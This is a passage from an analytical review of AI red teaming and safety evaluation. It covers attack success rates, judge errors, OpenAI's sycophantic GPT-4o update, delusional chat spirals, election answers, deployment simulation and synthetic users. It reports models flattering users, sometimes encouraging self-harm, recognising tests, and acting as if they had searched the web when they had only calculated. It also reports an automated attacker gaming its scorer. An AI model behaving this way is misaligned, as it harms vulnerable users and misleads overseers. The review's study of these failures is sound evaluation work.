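The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the choice of target. In the study's statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm altered those odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target. The main patterns also appeared when a leading commercial model served as the attacker or the target.

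Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. Their results fit this view but do not measure coverage directly, because a success rate measures how often attacks work rather than how many different harms they expose. An instruction with examples might raise the rate by producing many versions of the same failure. The study also had no human participants, and people might respond differently to the same wording.

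### How red teamers choose what to test

Testers may choose which harms to test for without learning much about users. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, including company staff, contractors and university researchers. Few had used user research to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers.

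Some participants worked from lists of forbidden words. One participant's team at a social media company divided up a keyword list and discussed only the words on it. Another participant, testing a government chatbot, received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Such a test could not detect a harmful answer that used only permitted words.

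User research sometimes revealed other kinds of harm. One participant described a survey suggesting that older people who received false information from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A judge reading one reply would not see that the harm includes people ignoring later alerts that are correct.

Of the 15 participants in the main study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate or did not suit their needs. Red teaming also tended to start after developers had built the software, when findings that required a redesign were unwelcome. The sample was small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so the study does not show how common these practices are. Newer tools may also have fixed some of these problems.

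### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. A comparison makes sense only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each validly measures what it is meant to measure.

Differences in counting can violate the first condition. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. But the researchers generated 392 replies per request for the new attack and used the most promising one, while they generated only one reply per request for the older attack. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

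The same thing could happen with the hotel chatbot, which gave wrong answers to 3% of 200 questions. If it has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong each time, testers who ask each question 50 times and count it as a success if any answer is wrong would get a rate of 78%, even though the chatbot is no worse than before.

Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated this with 160 requests from an earlier study. They sent each unmodified request to a model 50 times, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in the earlier study had a success rate of 88% against that model. The two studies used different judges, but the small gap suggests much of the attack's apparent power could have come from repetition.

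Prompts can make measurements less valid if complying with them is harmless. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

Judges add their own errors. If a system's true failure rate is α, the expected attack success rate is:

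Expected rate = (share of harmful replies flagged × α) + (share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − α))

Suppose two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, so the expected measured failure rate is 46%. It flags 90% and 30% of the second system's, which gives 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge misses fewer of its harmful replies and wrongly flags more of its harmless ones.

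Wan and colleagues measured such errors by running eight judges on the same replies from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the replies and considered 48 of them harmful. The results for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 41/48 = 0.85 | 41/68 = 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45/48 = 0.94 | 45/65 = 0.69 |
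| HarmBench classifier | 27/48 = 0.56 | 27/33 = 0.82 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13/48 = 0.27 | 13/58 = 0.22 |

The calculations resemble those for thoroughness and validity, but the standard is one person's judgement of harm rather than a record of what happened to users. Some misses also reflect which kinds of harm a judge covers. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation.

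The choice of judge could even reverse a conclusion. Attack success rates for Llama-2 and Llama-3 were 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI Moderation. Human labels put them at 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Large differences were more robust, and one of the two attacks in the study was far more successful than the other under all eight judges.

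### What counts as a false alarm

In red teaming, a finding can be a false alarm because the judge made an error, because no real user would elicit the output, or because the output harms nobody.

Judge errors are the easiest to check, since a person can reread the reply. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama-3's replies that the human annotator did not count as harmful. Of these, 32 appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Such errors can outnumber the real findings when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of the hotel chatbot's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The judge will flag 5.85% of all answers, and about 85% of those flags will be wrong.

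Automated attackers can make this worse by learning to exploit the scoring. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes an attacker that scored highly without providing meaningful evidence of a weakness in the defence.

To judge whether a real user would elicit an output, testers need to know who uses the system. If the chatbot quotes the wrong price for a stay beginning on 30 February, the error is real but no guest is likely to see it. If a chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon, testers should not dismiss the finding just because nobody made such a request last month, since a single malicious user could cause great harm. The threat model has to specify whether a test concerns ordinary guests or determined attackers.

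An output can also break a rule without hurting anyone. Wan and colleagues describe a model that answered a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. The check for refusal phrases counted this as a successful attack because the model had not refused. They therefore distinguish doing what a harmful request asks from producing something that could cause harm.

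### Comparisons with real conversations

Two recent studies partly compare test results with ordinary use. Neither matches individual findings between testing and use, so neither provides a thoroughness score.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI could predict changes in the rate of misbehaviour when it released a new model. One method used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The researchers then measured the actual rates in conversations after release.

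The analysis covered kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. Where the methods could be compared, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Prompts chosen because they cause trouble may therefore be a poor guide to what will become more common in ordinary use. However, real users wrote both sets of prompts, so the study does not show how model-written attacks would have performed.

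The random sample had weaknesses too. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. A random sample will usually miss very rare harms as well. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it, so targeted red teaming is still needed for such cases.

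Williams and colleagues also found that models can easily recognise many tests. A model asked to classify conversations labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional evaluations, and 5.4% of real conversations. The evaluations included tests of coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, a red team may miss failures even when the team asks about the right harm.

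The second study comes from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The agency tested them with scripted prompts, human red teamers and field testers, who were people using the applications for ordinary purposes. It published example risk scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10:

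| Application | Scripted prompts | Human red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The first two applications looked safer with the scripted prompts than in the tests with people, while the meal planner looked much riskier. Each script had only three to eight prompts, so a few bad answers could greatly affect the score. NIST also combined annotators' labels with testers' questionnaire answers for the two human tests, but had only labels for the scripted prompts. The TV guide's risk score was higher in field testing than in red teaming only because of the questionnaires. Based on the annotators' labels alone, it scored 3.75 in red teaming and 3.58 in field testing. Each score summarises a whole set of conversations, so it can't be used to work out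 how many of the problems in field testing also came up in the scripted tests or red teaming.

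## Harms that testing missed and real use revealed

Individual incidents can also show what tests miss. For each one, we can ask what the company tested, what users then experienced, and whether a practical test would have found the problem.

Such cases cannot show how often testing fails, because they include only harms that testing did not prevent. A company that finds a fault before release can fix it and has little reason to announce it. Even the list of failures is incomplete, since it includes only harms that someone noticed and traced to a chatbot.

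### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

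OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's skills and behaviour gave generally good results. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the favourable results from users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

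More user testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also used such ratings to judge A/B tests. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores well on tests that use those ratings. A think-aloud test might also have missed the problem, because someone who enjoys being agreed with has no difficulty to report.

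In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A longer trial might therefore have exposed the problem, but the trial's length was probably not its only weakness, since two days of full release were enough to expose it. The full release also gave many more people a chance to complain in their own words, and OpenAI thanked those who did.

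OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 that documented the behaviour in language models. OpenAI's published principles discouraged it, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But none of the tests required before release measured it, and OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for it. The company has since promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

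This case is weak evidence that the experts were right and the users wrong, because the experts were mainly worried about the model's tone and style. If we match predictions to harms strictly, a feeling that something is "slightly off" hardly counts as predicting that a model will encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI also does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, so we cannot tell how often it would have acted on a false alarm if it had always followed their advice.

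Testing each change separately would not have been enough either. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the problem by weakening the part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

### Delusions and dependence in long conversations

Some people have had conversations with chatbots that lasted for hundreds of messages and drew them further into false beliefs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots, according to them or their families. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or brought an AI system to life. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

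The researchers had a language model label each message. In a sample that they also labeled themselves, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. By these labels, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romantic messages may not have prolonged the conversations, because people who were already attached to a chatbot may have been more likely both to write them and to keep talking.

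The researchers also checked by hand which messages expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. They found 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the person to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. After the 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, a third of cases in one place and 17% in another.

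These percentages describe people who volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. They therefore do not measure how common such conversations are. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, involved emotional support, advice or companionship, but most of those may be harmless.

In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. Their allegations included that ChatGPT had caused dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Even a complete chat log cannot show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot. The following month, 42 state attorneys general asked chatbot developers to adopt safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies.

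OpenAI was researching emotional reliance before the April 2025 update, but had not made that research part of its release tests. It wrote afterwards that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The company could therefore have imagined the harm, but its tests had fallen behind how people used the product.

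A simulation could have revealed some of the problem. In Spiral-Bench, an automated test from the summer of 2025, one model plays a suggestible user for 20 turns while another grades the chatbot's replies. GPT-4o was much more sycophantic in this test than its successor, GPT-5, and more likely to escalate the conversation. But by then journalists were already reporting cases of delusion. The test shows that simulated users can expose this kind of harm once someone knows to look for it.

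Single-message tests would miss how replies change during a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of Spiral-Bench's scenarios on the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o and GPT-5 advised the simulated user to seek help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most often at the fourth turn and less often later, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often until near the end. The simulated user was not always believable. In one conversation, it kept typing while saying it was in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with the story.

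Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *DelusionEval* by building a test from the logs of 18 of the harmed users. They took 589 extracts of up to 20 messages, gave newer models each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and had a judge model check the next reply for 16 behaviours. They never added the replies to the conversation, so every model received the same history.

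When the researchers included another 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, after they accounted for how the chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. A company that tested only short conversations would have underestimated some of these harms, though not necessarily all.

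The test also shows how selecting known failures can make a newer model look better than it is. The researchers chose extracts because they contained harmful behaviour, and 86.2% of the original replies were delusional by their criteria. When they ran GPT-4o on the same histories again, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, although it had written most of the original ones. A chatbot's replies vary, and the researchers had picked conversations where the replies had turned out badly. GPT-5.4's rate was 15.6%, a large improvement on 50.3% but a smaller one than a comparison with 86.2% would suggest.

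Replaying old conversations cannot show whether a newer model would have led people into the same situation. A model that questioned a user's theory in the third message might have ended the conversation long before it reached the messages used in the test. A newer model might also lead some people into trouble that GPT-4o never caused, which the old logs would not include.

### Voting questions and the developer interface

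Testers usually use a program to send messages directly to a model through its developer interface, or API. Most people use a website or app, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and features. A dispute before the American elections of November 2026 concerned this difference.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reports that testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about the practical details of voting. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, including about a third of Claude's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web.

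Anthropic had tested its models on elections, but its published results did not measure the accuracy of their answers, so a model could do well and still give someone the wrong deadline. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections, half of them harmful requests and half legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8%, refusing the harmful requests and helping with the others. In a separate test, it searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms.

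In a larger test in June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They had consulted election officials to make the questions realistic. In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Sonnet 4.6 gave an accurate and complete answer 64% of the time. Across all six models, the average share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish.

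The same researchers asked leading questions based on false claims about elections, such as claims of postal voting fraud. No model endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time. A team that tested only these questions would have found little wrong, even though voters with ordinary questions often received incomplete or incorrect answers. The comparison is rough, because rejecting a well-known falsehood is easier than giving every detail a voter needs.

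De la Fuente and colleagues used the developer interface for five of the six models, and acknowledged that voters might see different answers. Kirgis and colleagues had measured such a difference by running the same simulated conversations through ChatGPT's website and through developer versions that OpenAI provided to represent it. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface than on the website, and recommended outside help one-fortieth as often. For GPT-5, the website was somewhat worse. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and two human graders agreed only moderately, but the difference in recommending help is too large to ignore.

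Anthropic's objection was therefore reasonable, but the website would not necessarily have given better answers. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires and finds that those from the developer interface were less hostile. Since either interface can give the worse answers, the best response to the objection is to repeat the test on the website, as the nonprofit did.

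Some safeguards also help people without correcting the answer. When someone asks about voting on Claude's website, a banner directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. A test of the developer interface would miss the banner, and so would a test of the website that graded only the text of the answer. If the answer gives a wrong deadline but the banner links to the right one, whether that counts as a failure depends on how many people follow the link, which neither test measures.

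Companies can also change a product while others are testing it. On 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now included voting information compiled with state and local officials. Answers collected earlier that month might no longer represent what voters saw. Kirgis and colleagues found a more abrupt change in GPT-5's developer version. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by early October the ratio had roughly reversed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that chatbots' answers also vary from person to person, and that researchers usually cannot recover past ones. It may be impossible to find out later what a particular voter was told.

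### Building tests from real conversations

Companies can reduce the gap between tests and use by taking test cases from real conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a method they call deployment simulation, in which a new model answers a sample of past ChatGPT messages and a grader model checks its replies.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median prediction error as a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour truly occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse.

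The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 large changes and difficult prompts predicted seven, but there were only 13 comparisons. Williams and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.4, the method was also more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable categories. Developers do not know before release which categories will be stable, so they cannot use the good results for large changes to decide which predictions to trust.

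Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. These differences caused, for example, the 21-fold underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, every prediction would have been correct to within a factor of about 2.5.

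Replaying real conversations may also reveal problems that nobody has listed. The browser trick first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search on simulated conversations for that model and found the behaviour. They conclude that the search would have found it before release. This is one example, and the behaviour was fairly common, but it suggests that an automated search can add to a list of harms when it has real conversations to search.

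It is less clear whether the method would have prevented the earlier cases. If OpenAI had replayed conversations before the April 2025 update, the new replies would have included flattery, but a grader would still have had to recognise the flattery as a fault.

The method can include a long conversation history, but it produces only one new reply, so it does not show how the user would respond or where the conversation would go next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve predictions of overall misbehaviour rates, but the people most vulnerable to delusions may be too few to affect those rates. The sample also excluded some conversations, including those with file attachments and those of people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

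OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A harm just below that rate could still occur almost 5,000 times in every billion messages.

The best evidence is also available only to the companies. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally cannot see real users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. With WildChat, 64% of their predictions about which of two models would misbehave less were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

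## Does the usability record apply to synthetic red teaming?

Many testers have to rely on simulated users and model-written attacks because they cannot see real conversations. Do these methods fail in the same way as usability inspection? The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Usability inspection misses many of the problems users have and predicts many that they do not have.
2. This happens because inspectors have a poor picture of users and their circumstances.
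3. Synthetic red teams share this weakness.
4. More runs do not repair it.

If all four premises are true, synthetic red teams will miss harms that depend on how people behave, however many conversations the teams generate. A direct test would compare the harms a synthetic red team found with the harms that users of the same system later suffered. None of the studies described so far did this, so the argument depends entirely on its premises.

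### How far the usability results can travel

CUE-4 counts against the first premise, because its inspection teams and user-test teams differed about as much as chance would predict. The flaws that Gray and Salzman found in the early experiments also count against it. However, Lauesen and Musgrove limit their conclusion to conditions like those of CUE-4, where leading professionals could use a live website with few common faults. Gray and Salzman mainly attacked claims about which method was better, and a count of what inspectors missed does not depend on those claims.

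*Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* raises a less familiar but more serious objection, that experiments test only one way of setting up a method, often an artificial one. For example, evaluators may get an hour or two for work that would normally take at least a day. User tests vary just as much. When nine teams tested one website with users, they chose different tasks and found different problems.

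Results from one inspection may not hold for another, and it is much less certain that they hold for a different technology. The first premise still holds if it claims only that skilled people regularly miss problems that users have. But the usability studies are no reason to expect that a synthetic red team would also miss a third to a half of the problems.

### Whether a poor picture of users is the cause

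User tests are themselves unreliable, which casts doubt on the second premise. Some of the inspectors' apparent errors are scoring errors, so they aren't evidence of how inspectors imagine users.

But unreliable scoring does not easily explain why the errors cluster. Accessibility guidelines did worst on whether blind visitors would find information where they expected it. Lauesen and Musgrove write that good reviewers who read a program's code find around 90% of its bugs and report few false ones. Reading a design for usability problems is similar work, but the results are much worse. One difference is that a usability problem depends on the user, while a bug is in the code whoever runs the program. The 90% is a rule of thumb, so the comparison is only suggestive.

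Inspectors also miss problems for reasons unrelated to users. The programmer in the Builder study sometimes wrongly judged that users would manage, but more often he left questions unanswered or had no task that covered the problem. A language model does not get tired of answering questions and can work through far more tasks. Only the misses caused by wrong beliefs about users are a reason to expect models to fail in the same way.

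### Simulators built from real conversations

Simulated users share the weakness when testers don't change their default behaviour. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) finds that they are more easily satisfied than real users and give much more positive feedback, so testers rarely see how a chatbot handles a complaint. It also finds that simulated users often ask for guidance on how to do something, while real users mostly want information or a piece of writing.

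Testers can avoid some of this by basing the simulated users on real conversations and connecting them to the live system. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) did both with three health chatbots on WhatsApp. One advised South African teachers and parents about hearing problems, one coached Kenyan women with diabetes, and one screened people in India for a breathing rehabilitation programme. Local staff compared the simulated users with samples of past conversations and asked for changes until they judged the simulated users representative.

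In more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation, the chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first but backed down when the user made light of it. One simulated user, 32 weeks pregnant, had noticed her baby moving less. When she suggested that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this could be normal. In the Kenyan tests, the chatbot stood by its urgent advice in only two of nine scenarios in which the user played down the symptoms. After the researchers changed its instructions and the software around it, it did so in all nine.

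Some of the faults were in that software. In one conversation, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, and the system ended the session when the user replied politely. In another, a user wrote about "voices telling me to harm the baby", and the message went to a menu instead of to the chatbot or a person. Testers who examined only the language model would have missed both.

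*SIM-UT* is a clear counterexample to the third premise in its general form, because the simulation exposed a dangerous failure that depended on how users behaved. But the researchers had to write the pushback into the scenarios, and earlier studies had already shown that models give way under such pressure. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that a simulation would discover a kind of behaviour nobody had thought of.

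Mittal and colleagues also did not compare their findings with what happened to the chatbots' real users, so they could not count the problems they missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the simulated users' messages and judged the replies, and it may have overlooked the same things in both roles. Mittal and Mundhra work for UserTrace, the company behind the method, so they have an interest in a good result.

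Checking whether a simulated user is realistic is also difficult. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, notes that there is no agreed standard for realism. Clinicians can rate the conversations, but they may compare them with therapy sessions, and people usually write to chatbots much more directly than they talk to a therapist. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians rated simulated teenagers without knowing which model had written each conversation, so they could not favour a particular model. However, they knew all the teenagers were simulated.

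Training a simulator on real users' messages has had mixed results. UserLM, a model trained this way, generally came closer to real users in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. But in the customer service tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, it scored 62.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, well below the best general-purpose models. It sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

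Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, mostly avoids the problem because the new model replies to a message that a real person wrote. The third premise does not apply to that reply, but it does apply once the test needs the user to respond. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red teaming and other checks.

### What more runs can and cannot repair

The scale of synthetic red teaming is a serious objection to the fourth premise. Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations. A sample of 1,000 real conversations has a 9.5% chance of including it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and researchers would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A language model can generate a million, and if the simulated users behaved like real ones, the harm would occur about 100 times. No group of human inspectors could search on this scale, so their record is a poor guide to what synthetic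 red teaming can find.

The result depends on how often the simulation reproduces the circumstances that lead to the harm:

| Conversations | How often the circumstances arise | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | As in real use | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 30,000 real | As in real use | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 simulated | As in real use | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 simulated | One-hundredth as often | 1 | 63% |
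| 1,000,000 simulated | Never | 0 | 0% |

More runs can therefore make up for a simulator that represents some people far too rarely, but not for one that leaves them out entirely. The fourth premise is true only of the people and situations left out, and a clean result does not show whether any were left out. Using several simulators helps only if they leave out different people. Zhou and colleagues say that agreement between simulators can show that a result does not depend on one model, but cannot replace a check with people.

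A large search also needs a very accurate judge. If a million conversations include 100 real cases, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100, people would have to read more than 10,000 transcripts to find those 100 cases.

The history of cryptography gives some support to Gaikwad's claim that automation cannot detect harms missing from a list. Automated attacks on ciphers improved for decades but never led to the discovery of side channels, which reveal a secret key through the time or electrical power a device uses. Researchers with a different background discovered them. This is only one case, and today's language models can draw on much broader knowledge than a program for breaking ciphers.

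Companies can also add user-reported harms to their lists after release. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. A harm in a language that few journalists cover may never reach the list.

Real conversations offer another way to extend a list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to examine users' responses to a model for signs of unknown failures. Sheahan argues that some failures inevitably appear only under the full range of real use. If this approach works, automation can find harms that nobody listed, but it needs real conversations to search, so some users will usually have encountered the failure already.

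### Outputs and predictions

The analogy also fails because the two methods produce different kinds of findings. An inspector who reports that a message will confuse receptionists is making a prediction, which may be wrong. If a probe gets the hotel's chatbot to promise a refund that the hotel does not give, the failure is already in the transcript, and a person can confirm it by checking the hotel's terms.

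*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are no others. The usability record on misses is therefore more relevant to red teaming than the record on false alarms. False alarms are less of a concern because a dangerous output that a person has checked did occur at least once, while a predicted usability problem may never occur.

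However, the output does not show how often users would receive it or whether it would injure anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a drug trial. The survival rate among the patients in the trial is a fact, but expecting the same rate among other patients is an inference. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, and testers have to specify which requests and conditions it covers and what counts as success. The definition of success also has to be sensible. If testers defined an undesirable reply as one containing the word "hibiscus", they could measure it perfectly and still learn nothing about safety.

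Red teams also make predictions before they begin. According to CSET, a company that organises an exercise is predicting how its model might affect the world, and those predictions determine who takes part and which scenarios they test. Inspectors list the problems they predict, so a user test can expose the wrong predictions. But if a red team wrongly predicts that a situation is harmless and never tests it, the results won't show the mistake.

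### Four harms that depend on users to different degrees

The usability record has little bearing on tests of whether a model gives dangerous instructions to people who ask for them on purpose, because this failure depends least on ordinary users. The attacker model does not have to write like a typical person, since a malicious user can copy any wording that works. If a model gives correct instructions for making a weapon, most of what the developer could have prevented has already happened. Testers can still overlook a type of weapon or attack.

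It is uncertain whether the instructions would help someone who could not have succeeded without them, because a reply can comply with a request and still be useless.

Medical advice depends much more on the person reading it. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany a description of a real patient's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treatment at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

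Participants who saw ChatGPT's advice made the right choice 54.8% of the time before seeing it and 54.2% after. They became more cautious. Their accuracy on emergencies rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, although there were too few emergencies for the change to be statistically significant, and their accuracy on cases suitable for home treatment fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. With Ada, participants' overall accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, still below Ada's own accuracy of 70% (19 of 27 cases). Testing Ada alone would have overestimated how well its users made these decisions.

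The trial does not show whether people misread the advice, disbelieved it or followed advice that was wrong. It used ChatGPT as it was in March 2024, and participants saw a single answer and could not ask about it. A newer system might do better, but grading only its answers cannot establish that.

The evidence about how people use such advice also conflicts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites evidence that patients act on a model's medical advice whatever its quality, but in the trial by Kopka and colleagues, 83% of the ChatGPT group kept their original choice. Designers of a simulated patient would have to choose one of these behaviors without knowing which is right. Usability inspectors have much the same difficulty when they judge whether users will notice or ignore a misleading message.

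Dependence that grows over weeks is harder still to simulate. The *SIM-UT* conversations stopped after ten turns. Longer ones would reveal more of the chatbot's behaviour, but not whether a real user would lose sleep or neglect friends. Testers can check whether a chatbot does things that might encourage dependence, such as telling a lonely user that it understands them better than their family does. They would need to observe real users over time to find out whether this makes them dependent.

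An ordinary user test would also miss dependence, because it lasts only about an hour. Satisfaction ratings could be misleading, as they were for the flattering version of GPT-4o. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy.

When a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the reason it is rare determines how much it depends on users. Suppose a chatbot usually states a drug's dose correctly but gets it wrong once in every 10,000 answers to the same question. Simulation is far better than a user test here, because testers could ask the question 100,000 times without a realistic user and expect about ten wrong answers.

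Suppose instead that the harm affects one user in 10,000, who takes a conflicting medicine and can describe it only by the colour of the pill. Repeating ordinary questions will not find this harm, however many times they are run, because someone has to think of such a user first. Local staff's knowledge is more useful here. The Indian scenarios in *SIM-UT* included people who knew their medicines mainly by colour and shape, and local staff had confirmed that the scenarios reflected real users.

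### What Friedler and colleagues think red teaming cannot assess

Harms can also be sorted by whether people can agree that they have found one. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, argue that red teaming works well for specific, clearly defined flaws in a technical system but cannot effectively assess the harms that arise when people use the system in society. It also works poorly for contested ideas such as fairness, because testers may disagree about whether an output is unfair.

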